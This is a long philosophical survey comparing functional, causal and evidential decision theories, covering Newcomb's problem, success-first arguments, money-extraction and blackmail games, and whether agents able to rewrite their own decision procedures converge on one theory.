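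In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, ESRogs took a middle position, arguing that most everyday concepts are "leaky abstractions", which work well in familiar conditions and break down outside them. A compass is a good guide to north in most places, but in Greenland it no longer points toward the geographic pole. Einstein showed that "at the same time" has no absolute meaning, yet physicists still use the phrase without confusing anyone. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can meet a short list of attractive conditions, but some voting systems are still better than others. ESRogs expects that nothing will satisfy every intuition attached to the word "rational" either. On this view, a claim that someone should one-box is best read as shorthand for several claims about consequences, the speaker's attitudes, and what listeners are likely to care about.

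Newcomb's problem seems to give a reason to doubt that any decision theory is correct. People want a theory that never recommends an act certain to make things worse and never advises its followers to abandon it. In cases with predictors, none of the leading theories meets both conditions. A realist can respond that when two supposed marks of a property conflict, we usually give up one of them rather than deny that the property exists. People who conclude that no act can both maximise happiness and avoid all cruelty do not generally infer that no act is right. Arrow's theorem, which shows that no ranked voting rule can meet a certain set of plausible conditions, is also compatible with either response. The choice between them therefore depends on how confident one already was that "rational" names a single thing.

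In *Comment on decision theory*, Rob Bensinger sets the normative question aside and explains why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, works on decision theory. He writes that counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination are a cluster of confusing issues, and that the confusion shows there are holes in our best understanding of what good reasoning is and how it works. The aim is not to make sure that future AI systems are "decision-theoretic". Progress on these issues need not establish a normative fact. A researcher could learn how to describe what would have happened if an algorithm had produced a different output, and everyone could use the result, including people who think that "rational" refers to nothing.

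This defence covers part of what proponents of FDT have claimed. Garfinkel observes that they have also presented FDT as a normative principle and called CDT and EDT incorrect. He writes that if there are no normative facts, this is like an atheist enthusiastically following a theological debate about which god is the true one. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that research into the normative question will help prevent large-scale accidents with AI, because knowing which acts are rational would not reveal which designs are dangerous. He is somewhat more hopeful about comparing algorithms, though there too, which one does best can depend on the alternative one imagines. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, the best algorithm for an agent to have been born with depends on whether the other player was born with it too.

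## Does the better theory win more?

Supporters of FDT often argue for it from results. People choose in order to get what they want, so a theory whose followers get more of what they want seems to have the better claim to be correct. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Rational choice serves the agent's goals, so a correct theory does not leave its followers with less than the followers of a rival theory would have, given the same goals, beliefs and luck.
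2. In every fair decision problem, followers of FDT end up with at least as much as followers of any rival theory, and in some they end up with more.
3. So the rival theories are incorrect, and FDT is the one left standing.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The argument is older than FDT. One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000, so one-boxers can ask, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" David Lewis used the question as the title of a 1981 paper. He answered, as Gibbard and Harper had a few years earlier, that the predictor rewards people for an irrational choice. On this view, the two-boxer never had a chance at the million because her opaque box was already empty when she arrived, and she took all the money available.

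James Joyce's version of the problem makes this answer easier to accept. A psychologist who is good at predicting your choices stops you on your way to the bank and offers you $1,000. He says that last Friday he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he predicted you would refuse the offer, and nothing if he predicted you would accept. The payoffs are the same as before, but it now seems odd to refuse the $1,000 as a way of getting rich.

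In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) quotes Joyce's version and agrees that refusing the money causes no gain. He objects only to the claim that the predictor pays people for being irrational. The predictor pays people it predicts will one-box, and whether one-boxing is irrational is the point in dispute. He thinks a causal theorist should just accept that rational agents do worse here.

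EDT agents do well in Newcomb's problem, but not if they can see into both boxes before choosing. Once an EDT agent knows the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so she takes both boxes. An accurate predictor expects this and leaves out the million. FDT agents take one box even when they can see the money, and they usually find the million in it.

Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their case for FDT on how well its agents do. FDT agents do better than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, better than EDT agents in the smoking lesion, and better than both in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine hiding decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter, in case she adopts the "correct" theory and gets less out of life. They limit their general claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and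 the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand.

### What makes a problem fair

Some problems have to be excluded when comparing theories, because any theory does badly if someone sets out to punish its followers. Greene compares this to a flu treatment that does worse than a placebo because somebody poisons every patient who receives it. He would count only *theory-extensional* problems, in which the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the theory an agent uses. Newcomb's problem qualifies, since the predictor considers only which boxes the agent will take, not why.

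Yudkowsky and Soares's own definition of a fair problem is harder to apply. Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and found it unconvincing, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory*, among other things, that "depends" can mean several things. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise, CDT supporters will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the agent's winnings also depend on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz can find a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, though not all, but he thinks it is peculiar and tailored to FDT.

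The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) describes another case. A predictor works out what you would do in Newcomb's problem, then gives you $1,000,000 if you would take both boxes and nothing if you would take one. Yudkowsky and Soares can exclude this case as unfair because the payment depends on behaviour in a different dilemma, but it is fair by Greene's definition because the predictor again looks only at behaviour. The choice of definition therefore affects how the theories score, and FDT's supporters need a reason to prefer the definition that excludes this case.

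*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) points out that Yudkowsky and Soares admit they cannot say exactly which problems are fair, and it calls an argument from success in an undefined class "pretty weak". Abram Demski, who defends FDT in the comments on the essay, concedes that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper "dropped the ball" on this. He suggests starting from UDT and considering only problems that can be drawn as a single-player game tree, with choices and chance events at the forks and a payoff at the end of each branch. Payoffs depend only on the branches taken, so the tree cannot include a punishment for using a particular theory. He would score agents by their expected payoff calculated from the start of the tree. Demski acknowledges that the model leaves out games with several players, and uncertainty about logic, which is a large part of what FDT was for.

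MacAskill had seen this standard in Demski's notes on a draft and thought it gave silly results. Suppose you once believed you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. Maximising expected value by your old beliefs seems to mean ordering avocado. Demski replies that policies can respond to information, so even by your old beliefs, "order whichever I turn out to like" was a better policy than "order avocado whatever happens".

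Demski wins the exchange about sandwiches, but his standard is hardly independent of the theory it favours. UDT agents score highest on expected value calculated from the start of the decision tree because UDT is defined as maximising that value. CDT agents likewise score highest if agents are judged by what their acts can be expected to cause at the moment of choice.

### Whose winnings to average

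MacAskill collected the phrases that Yudkowsky and Soares use for success. Sometimes they mean utility over an agent's life, sometimes the average over many repetitions of one dilemma, and sometimes what she would have received in possible worlds other than her own. The differences matter most when the boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, and compare agents who always take one box with agents who always take both, whatever they see:

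| | Average over all who play | Those who see a full box | Those who see an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $990,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Always take both boxes | $11,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers among people who see the million and also among people who don't, yet their overall average is far lower. Similarly, one hospital may have better survival rates than another for both mild and severe cases but a worse rate overall, because a larger share of its patients are severe cases.

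Schwarz thinks a theory should be judged by the choice it recommends in the situation the agent faces, since the predictor has already decided which situation that is. A commenter on his post replied that with a reliable predictor, the situations in which CDT comes out ahead are rare, so FDT still does better on the whole. Schwarz granted that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average, but he thought a more adequate test would compare results across a wide range of decision problems, however these came about. He added that neither he nor the commenter could prove which test was better.

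The question about the daughter is about overall averages, and MacAskill answers that it depends on what world she lives in. If predictors had filled boxes long ago and he knew what was in them but she did not, he would hope she followed CDT, because she would then take both boxes. If he didn't know the contents either, he would hope she followed EDT or FDT. He adds that the best procedure for a real person is a collection of rough rules that doesn't resemble any of these theories.

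Schwarz would give her different values. In his prisoner's dilemma, each of two clones goes to prison for five years if both confess and for one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A CDT agent who cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own does at least as well by staying silent, whatever the clone does. Schwarz thinks evolution may have worked this way, producing people who care about others and have a vengeful streak. This is a good point about how to design a successful agent, but a weaker defence of CDT against the first premise, which compares theories for agents with the *same* goals.

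### Greene's experiments

Greene gives the most developed defence of judging decision theories by their results. He calls theories designed to meet this standard *success-first* theories, and he wants decision theorists to study them as pharmacologists study drugs, by changing one thing, holding other influences fixed and comparing outcomes. These are thought experiments, because a decision theory is supposed to work in possible situations as well as actual ones.

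Greene takes inspiration from the economist Thomas Schelling. In one game, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. Textbook game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, so it recommends picking at random, which wins half the time. A large majority of people say "heads" and win much more often. Schelling thought that whatever rule works best in such a game is a rational rule, even if no one can derive it from axioms.

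An experiment needs facts about the world, not only the agent's beliefs about it. Greene stipulates that the agent's credences match the objective chances, so that mistaken beliefs can't distort the result. He also gives the agent unlimited ability to calculate and admits only theory-extensional problems. The experimenter can then work out the average payoff.

As with the comparisons on Gerdes's list, the result depends on what the experimenter varies. If she varies the agent's *act* and holds fixed everything the act does not cause, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. If she varies the agent's *theory* from before the prediction is made, agents whose theory recommends one-boxing earn about $1,000,000 in both versions, and agents whose theory recommends two-boxing earn about $1,000. Someone who thinks that only causal effects matter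 can therefore still favour one-boxing, if she measures the effects of theories rather than of acts.

This approach handles the smoking lesion well. In *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the same blogger argues that EDT agents do better on average than anyone else in this problem, because they are less likely to smoke and smokers tend to have the lesion. In Greene's experiment, neither the agent's act nor her theory affects who has the lesion, so converting people to EDT would leave their health unchanged and deprive them of the pleasure of smoking.

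Greene varies the theories in his experiments because false beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can all keep people from their goals, but he thinks it would be strange if their rationality did so too. That is the first premise of the argument from performance, and a committed two-boxer will not accept it. She thinks rationality belongs to acts, and that someone who always acts well can still suffer because of what others predict about her. Greene makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree, but his experiments depend on an answer to that disagreement.

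Greene's standard also supports FDT less than its supporters claim. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, her theory could not have influenced it, and Greene says an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced her, not her rationality. But FDT makes no exception for such early predictions. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in all appropriate experiments, which directly challenges the second premise.

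None of the earlier success-first theories he examines fully satisfies him:

- **David Gauthier** recommended acting on the plan that maximised expected utility at some earlier time, but he did not say which time. A time before the prediction favours one-boxing, and a later time favours two-boxing.
- **Edward McClennen's** agents keep resolutions they have actually made. Someone who first hears of the prediction when she sees the boxes has made none, so she takes both.
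- **Christopher Meacham's** agents follow the strategy they would have chosen with their initial credences, before they had any evidence. On a causal reading, such an agent has to ask how likely it is that the prediction still lies ahead of her. Committing to one box gives up $1,000 and gains $1,000,000 if she is early enough, so with a near-perfect predictor she commits only if that probability is above 0.001. Greene doubts that anyone without evidence would have a definite credence about this.

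Greene thinks that FDT might solve Meacham's problem, because it replaces questions about time and causation with questions about the output of a function.

### Whose algorithm changes

Greene's experimenter changes the theory of a single agent. Garfinkel remarks that in the prisoner's dilemma, the best algorithm depends on whether the other player has it too, which raises the question of how many agents the experimenter should change. Suppose each player's algorithm simply cooperates or defects, with the earlier payoffs of $1,000,000 each for mutual cooperation and $1,000 each for mutual defection.

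If the experimenter replaces only one player's algorithm, defecting earns $1,000 more, whatever the other player's algorithm does. If she gives both players the same new algorithm, cooperating earns $999,000 more. She could also use a large population in which each agent meets another with the same algorithm with probability *m*, and otherwise meets one with the opposite algorithm. Cooperators then earn more on average only when *m* is above 0.5005, the same threshold at which EDT favours cooperating with an imperfect copy.

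With an exact copy, it seems natural to change both algorithms, since otherwise the players would stop being copies. The right approach is less clear for two people who learned decision theory from the same book. An FDT supporter will say the experimenter should change whatever depends on the agent's decision function, but that comparison uses FDT's own account of dependence to decide how well FDT performs.

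Schwarz supports the point with a case he calls Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He is sure a child would make his life miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so under FDT he should have the child. A CDT agent in his position takes his own existence for granted, stays childless and has a much better life.

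A commenter objected that the story leads to an infinite regress, since the father must have reasoned the same way about the grandfather, and so on back to an ancestor with no such reason to have children. The commenter added that even if fathers and sons only tend to choose alike, following FDT makes a person more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. Schwarz is right if we change only the man's theory. If we change the whole family line's theory, FDT's followers gain something they value, which is being alive. A survey of living people would never detect this benefit because it would leave out the people who were not born.

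### A bet that causal decision theorists lose

A CDT agent can say that she was never able to get the million. She would be harder to excuse if she chose to pay to enter a game and lost. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes such a game. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may purchase one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and the buyer knows all this.

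Whichever box the buyer chooses has a 0.25 probability of containing $3. The seller's expected profit, and the buyer's expected loss, is therefore $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. EDT and FDT agents don't buy a box, so they keep their dollar.

A CDT agent values the boxes using his beliefs about them before he takes his own choice into account. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his credences that the seller predicted no purchase, a purchase of the first box and a purchase of the second, so that the three add up to 1. The first box is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. By CDT's calculation, buying that box has an expected value of at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys. Once he has paid, he believes, as the seller does, that his box is probably empty.

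The authors then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her $0.20. He knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing on both days.

Defenders of CDT reply to the two-day version that the buyer on Monday cannot control what he does on Tuesday. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* gives this reply to a similar case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which CDT permits a pair of choices that pays $50 less than another available pair, whatever the predictor has done. Schwarz holds that an agent should treat her future acts as if they were someone else's. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought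 this about alone. Likewise, the buyer on Monday cannot choose to refuse on both days, and can only pay $0.20 or let his later self lose $0.25.

That is a reasonable defence of what he does on Monday, but it doesn't apply to the original offer, where the buyer makes only one choice and can decline at no cost. A CDT supporter might say that a buyer who sees the trap in that offer will deliberate until he is evenly undecided between the boxes. If the seller can't predict how he will break the tie, the box he picks is full half the time and he gains $0.50 on average. If she can predict it, he again loses $0.25 on average.

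Oesterheld and Conitzer think the buyer can rarely count on being unpredictable. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict its purchase perfectly, but she needs far less accuracy than that. With 55% accuracy, she could put $2.10 in each box she fills. CDT would still value one of the boxes at $0.05 or more above its price, and she would make about $0.055 per sale. If the buyer can toss a coin, the seller can watch for the toss and empty both boxes if it happens. Tossing the coin then *causes* a loss, so CDT advises against it.

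CDT's supporters can still accept the loss and say that the agent chose as well as he could given what was already in the boxes. They say the same about Newcomb's problem, but the answer is less comfortable here because anybody able to predict CDT agents would have a financial motive to make them this offer, whereas a predictor who hands out millions is unlikely to appear.

### XOR Blackmail

EDT agents keep their money in that game but pay in another one. In XOR Blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares use against EDT, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She receives a letter from an honest and highly accurate predictor, who has found out whether the rumour is true and predicted how she would respond to the letter. It asks for $1,000 and explains that the predictor sends it only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites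 and will not pay. ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both".)

An EDT agent pays, reasoning that if she pays, she can be confident that her house is sound and she has lost only $1,000, while if she refuses, she almost certainly has termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

Suppose 1% of the houses in such rumours have termites and the predictor is perfect. Agents who would refuse to pay get the letter only when they have termites, and their average loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Agents who would pay lose the same average amount to termites. They also get the letter and pay $1,000 whenever their house is sound, which adds 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 to their average loss. The predictor collects this money only from EDT agents.

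An EDT supporter can instead average only over people who *receive the letter*. Among them, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, so she can ask the refusers the old question, "Why ain'cha rich?" A critic might reply that the two groups' houses already differed before anyone chose, which is how Lewis reasoned about the boxes. Or he might reply that we should count everyone who heard the rumour, which means evaluating policies from a time before the letter arrived, as UDT does.

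### Whether any measure is neutral

The two games allow a test that at least looks impartial, which is whether other people can make money from an agent who could refuse them at no charge. Both sides agree that CDT agents pay in the first game, EDT agents pay in the second, and FDT agents pay in neither. This is the best evidence in the debate that FDT agents do better by a measure other than FDT's own. It still falls well short of establishing the second premise, which covers every fair problem and not just these two. Agents who follow an updateless version of EDT, which uses ordinary conditional probabilities to choose a policy in advance, also refuse both times. The games therefore favour a group of theories over CDT and ordinary EDT, but they don't favour FDT over the others in that group.

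The test is also not completely neutral, because it counts a theory's losses over everyone who might receive the offer or the letter. Schwarz rejects that kind of count and asks instead how well an agent did in the situation she was actually in. MacAskill illustrates the same disagreement with a case in which FDT tells an agent to take a box that she can see contains a bomb. Her policy is better on average over everyone the predictor might have examined, but it is terrible for the people who are looking at the bomb.

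No decision theory can win on every measure. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a theory must recommend taking either one box or both when the agent sees the million. An agent who follows a one-boxing theory then leaves with $1,000 less than a two-boxer looking at the same boxes, but agents who follow a two-boxing theory seldom see the million at all.

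## Would agents rewrite themselves to follow the same theory?

An agent can sometimes see that, by the standard of her own decision theory, she would do better following a different one. Some supporters of FDT think this suggests where reflection leads. If agents who start with other theories would switch, and agents who follow FDT would not, then reflective agents should end up at FDT or something close to it.

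### Parfit's hitchhiker

The usual starting point is a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers her a ride to the city if she will pay from a cash machine when they arrive. Nobody can make her pay once she is there. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the fee is $1,000, being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy.

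A CDT agent who reaches the city keeps her money, since paying cannot cause a ride that is already over. An EDT agent also keeps hers, because she already knows she is safe, so paying would give her no further evidence of rescue and would leave her $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay.

Suppose the driver takes everyone who seems honest. An agent who will pay gets the ride with probability 0.99, so her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent who will not pay gets the ride only if the driver misjudges her, and her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. While she is still in the desert, a CDT agent should therefore be willing to spend up to $979,010 on a device that will force her to pay the driver.

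An FDT agent pays without any commitment device, for the same reason that she takes one box when both boxes are transparent. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two problems have the same structure, yet many people want to pay the driver and also take both boxes. They suspect that people treat the problems differently because of the framing, or because refusing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life.

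Philosophers call the use of such a device *binding*. Schwarz describes it as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. He considers it uncontroversial that anyone who can bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But binding usually requires a sacrifice. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives as examples tying one's hands or staking one's livelihood, and describes it as strange that a rational agent should gain by having fewer options. An FDT agent who faces an accurate predictor makes the choice she would have liked to commit to, without such a sacrifice and without needing an opportunity to commit.

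### The argument from self-modification

A computer program might be able to edit its own decision procedure, which would be a very thorough kind of binding. The argument about such agents runs:

1. A CDT agent who can rewrite her decision procedure, and who expects to meet predictors, will stop using CDT.
2. An FDT agent in the same position will keep using FDT.
3. So agents who can rewrite themselves will end up with FDT or something like it, whichever theory they started with.

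The first premise is well supported. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* claims that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would quickly rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A CDT agent learns that someone is about to copy her and that she will then play against the copy. If she does nothing, both will defect and she will get 1. If she rewrites herself before she is copied so that she cooperates with the copy, the copy will inherit the change and she will get 2. Her rewrite *causes* the copy to cooperate, so CDT recommends it.

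An agent who stays with CDT can end up paying to restrict her own later choice, then paying again to remove the restriction. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a hypothetical CDT agent who learns in advance that she will face Newcomb's problem. She pays $100 for an armed assistant who will threaten to shoot her if she takes the second box. When the time comes to choose, she would pay another $100 to make the assistant leave.

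For the second premise, Yudkowsky and Soares use a blackmail case. The blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the agent sends $1,000 within a day, and she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay once the program is running, so they get blackmailed. An FDT agent refuses, so the blackmailer usually leaves that agent alone. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment with probability 0.0009, refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, less than the $1,000 that a paying agent always loses.

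Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent who receives the letter anyway would not want to switch to CDT for the afternoon, because she reckons that an algorithm that switched whenever a letter arrived would attract more letters. They conclude that FDT is stable under reflection in fair problems "so far as we know". The claim fails outside fair problems, because an FDT agent would also rewrite herself if she learned that somebody was about to fine everyone who used FDT.

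Self-endorsement is also easy to achieve. Arbital's example is a theory that always picks the first option in alphabetical order. Its followers would keep it, since "Alphabetical Decision Theory" comes before "Causal Decision Theory". So self-endorsement can't show that a theory is correct, though a lack of it might still count against the theory.

The larger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises establish that CDT agents would abandon CDT and that FDT agents would keep FDT, but not which theory the CDT agents would adopt.

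### What a CDT agent would become

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite herself at 9:00 and will face Newcomb's problem at noon. If a 99% accurate predictor will examine her at 10:00, her rewrite will affect its prediction, so she wants her noon self to take one box.

If the predictor instead examined her at 8:00, it could be just as accurate, because it could work out from her state then how she would rewrite herself at 9:00. But nothing she did at 9:00 could change a prediction made an hour earlier. Whatever was in the opaque box, her noon self would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

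She therefore turns herself into an agent that takes one box if the predictor examined her after 9:00 and both boxes if it examined her before. Supporters of logical decision theories call this successor *son-of-CDT*. Arbital describes it as following logical decision theory for correlations that arise after the rewrite and CDT for earlier ones. The 8:00 predictor foresees that she will take both boxes, so it usually leaves the opaque box empty. Son-of-CDT averages $11,000 against that predictor, while an FDT agent would average $990,000.

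The same pattern appears with twins. If someone copies the agent at 8:00 and both copies can rewrite themselves at 9:00, they will make the same change, but each thinks she cannot influence the other's rewrite. In Soares and Fallenstein's game, if the other player cooperates with probability *p*, a cooperating successor gets 2*p* on average and a defecting successor gets 2*p* + 1. Both copies therefore install a defecting successor and end up with 1. The agent would have arranged to cooperate if she had acted before the copying, even though her preferences were the same then.

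Soares and Fallenstein call their most damaging case Retro Blackmail. A researcher has read an agent's *original* source code and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. The agent can disable the virus by paying $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay, and the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher decides. Installing a patch that rules out paying would seem to solve the agent's problem, since the researcher could predict from the original code that the agent would do so.

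A CDT agent declines the patch. It reasons that the researcher's forecast depends on how its original code behaves, so patching itself now has no causal effect on the forecast. If the virus is coming anyway, a patched agent will lose $150 million and an unpatched one $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent convinced the virus is coming would pay $49 million to avoid the patch. Any theory that CDT agents would adopt has the same weakness, so rewriting earlier doesn't help if the researcher has the code from before the rewrite.

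Timing is only a rough guide to son-of-CDT's behaviour, because a CDT agent rewriting herself cares about what the rewrite will cause. The rewrite can't affect a prediction made at noon from an 8:00 backup, which was saved before the rewrite. It also can't affect the choice of a stranger who happens to reason exactly as she does but has never encountered her or her code. Son-of-CDT therefore defects against that stranger, even if they first meet years later.

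Even two CDT agents may not converge. Suppose one gains the ability to rewrite itself at 9:00 and the other at 11:00, and a predictor examines both at 10:00. The first will take one box and the second will take both. Neither successor's own rule gives it a reason to adopt the other's.

### What an EDT agent would become

Soares and Fallenstein say only that EDT suffers from a similar instability for similar reasons. If we work through the same cases, an EDT agent also rewrites herself at 9:00, but into a different kind of agent. She chooses the successor whose installation would be the best news. Installing a one-boxing successor is evidence that a predictor who examined her at 8:00 forecast one-boxing, since the predictor could foresee the rewrite. Her successor therefore takes one box no matter when the predictor examined her. It also cooperates with a twin from 8:00, because each twin's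 rewrite is evidence about the other's.

An EDT agent needs to change because of what she may *learn* before she acts. In XOR Blackmail, the case of the letter about termites, a policy of refusing loses less on average than one of paying. At 9:00, before she has seen a letter, she prefers to refuse, but she knows that she would pay after reading one. So she installs a successor that refuses.

If the letter arrived at 8:50, however, installing a successor that refuses to pay would be evidence that her house has termites, so she pays. Her successor is the updateless version of EDT, except that it takes for granted everything she knew by 9:00.

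| Situation | Son-of-CDT | EDT's successor | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, examination at 10:00 | One box | One box | One box |
| Newcomb's problem, examination at 8:00 | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Prisoner's dilemma, copying at 10:00 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Prisoner's dilemma, copying at 8:00 | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| XOR Blackmail, letter at 10:00 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
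| XOR Blackmail, letter at 8:50 | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

CDT and EDT agents would also differ over smoking. Yudkowsky observed that a CDT agent would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction, but would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because this would do nothing for her health. An EDT agent who applies the plain formula would bind herself in both cases.

Self-modification therefore produces partial convergence at most. The agents come to agree about many problems that begin after the rewrite, but their decisions in other problems still depend on the theory they started with. For an agent that started with CDT, what matters is which predictions the rewrite could causally affect. For one that started with EDT, it is what evidence the agent had when it rewrote itself. This difference might never affect how an agent deals with predictors if it rewrote itself before anyone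 had studied it, but it could often affect a program whose original code is public.

### Does a theory have to endorse itself?

Even partial convergence would be awkward for CDT if the correct theory had to recommend its own use. Bensinger and Garfinkel debated this on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bensinger objected that CDT's followers should want to stop following it, and that they need the power to modify themselves to do well even by CDT's standard. He also objected that they would adopt an ugly hybrid, son-of-CDT, even though simpler theories are available. In his example, a woman adopts son-of-CDT at 20. When she decides whether to vote, she considers how she and her friends came to think alike the summer after her birthday, but ignores that they had the same teachers throughout childhood.

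Garfinkel doubted that she would count either, because modifying only herself doesn't cause her friends to vote. Bensinger replied that she can control *future* copies of herself, because a commitment she makes before the copying determines how they will behave. Both points are sound, but Bensinger's covers fewer cases than his example suggested. Her friends aren't copies, so rewriting herself affects their votes only to the extent that they respond to the change.

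Garfinkel granted that CDT's failure to endorse itself is some intuitive evidence against it as a criterion of rightness. He gave more weight to the principle "Don't Make Things Worse", which UDT violates. He also noted that philosophers seldom reject a moral theory because it recommends making decisions by some other procedure. Utilitarians, for instance, often advise against utilitarian calculation.

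Bensinger answered that CDT agents would themselves arrange to stop obeying the principle, since obeying it as a general policy makes things worse. He asked why they wouldn't switch to UDT completely once they had given up the feature that made CDT attractive. Garfinkel replied that he didn't see how the elegance of a recommended procedure bears on whether the criterion behind it is true. He admitted that he had little beyond intuition to support ranking the two considerations as he did.

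The comparison with utilitarianism is imperfect. Utilitarians avoid calculation partly because it is slow, and a faster mind would have less reason to avoid it. But CDT would still do badly with predictors if the agent had unlimited computing power. Utilitarians also avoid calculation because people react badly to those who calculate, and a predictor responds to a two-boxer in much the same way. The analogy works in this respect, so Garfinkel's point still holds.

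Joyce defends CDT in a similar way. In his version of Newcomb's problem, Rachel takes the $1,000 and Irene refuses it. Rachel can admit that she wishes she were Irene's type. In the passage Arbital quotes, Joyce explains that she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Arbital replies that Rachel's algorithm is determining her type at that very moment, and that she gives up the million only because she believes she has no control over it. Rachel can accept that her choice reveals her type and still deny that it affects how much the psychologist deposited.

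Arbital also argues from simplicity. A CDT supporter needs one theory of rational choice and another of the irrational algorithm that a rational agent would force on her future self, while a logical decision theorist needs only one theory. Arbital compares CDT to a theory of evidence that is sensible except for a rule that we should always believe what Fred in accounting says. This objection would be strong if both theories answered the same question, but in the exchange with Bensinger, Garfinkel distinguished claims about which act is rational from procedures for making decisions. Someone who accepts that distinction will expect two theories.

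*Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* uses that separation to argue against FDT, calling it a fine account of what type of agent to be, at least in many circumstances, but a terrible account of what it is wise to do. In the comments, Wei Dai doubted that one could just stay with CDT. He says people seem to have *indexical* values, meaning that each person cares especially about whoever they find themselves to be. Once people could modify themselves, they would have an incentive to give up these values along with CDT, because UDT requires a utility function that stays fixed whatever the agent observes. If he is right, agents who rewrite themselves may change what they want as well as how they choose. Dai calls the question of what to do about indexical values a big open problem.

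### Rational irrationality and resolute choice

Philosophers had debated similar questions before anyone proposed FDT. Parfit used the hitchhiker to discuss the self-interest theory, on which each person should do whatever will be best for herself. Someone who always acted on it would be left in the desert if she couldn't hide her intentions. Parfit called a theory *indirectly self-defeating* when trying to achieve its aims makes people achieve them less well. He denied that this refutes the self-interest theory, because it implies that people should acquire other motives if they can.

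Parfit supported this with a case adapted from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational, so threats stop working on him. Parfit held that it was rational to take the drug, but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. He would presumably treat son-of-CDT the same way, as a condition that it can be rational to bring about in oneself.

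David Gauthier took the other side in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), arguing that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit's drugged man is a problem for this view. In a 1994 paper, Gauthier proposed a narrower test, under which an agent should carry out a plan only if she can expect to do better by it than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker's plan to pay passes, because paying $1,000 is better than dying in the desert. The test gives a different answer from FDT when a blackmailer mistakenly sends the letter to an agent who planned to refuse. She would lose $1,000,000 by sticking to her plan but would have lost only $1,000 without it, so under Gauthier's test she should pay.

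Edward McClennen distinguished *sophisticated* from *resolute* choice. A sophisticated agent predicts what she will want later and picks the best plan that she will carry out. In the desert, she makes no promise and gets no ride. A resolute agent picks the best plan overall and then keeps to it, so she pays. She needs no device, but she must be able to act against what she would otherwise prefer at the cash machine.

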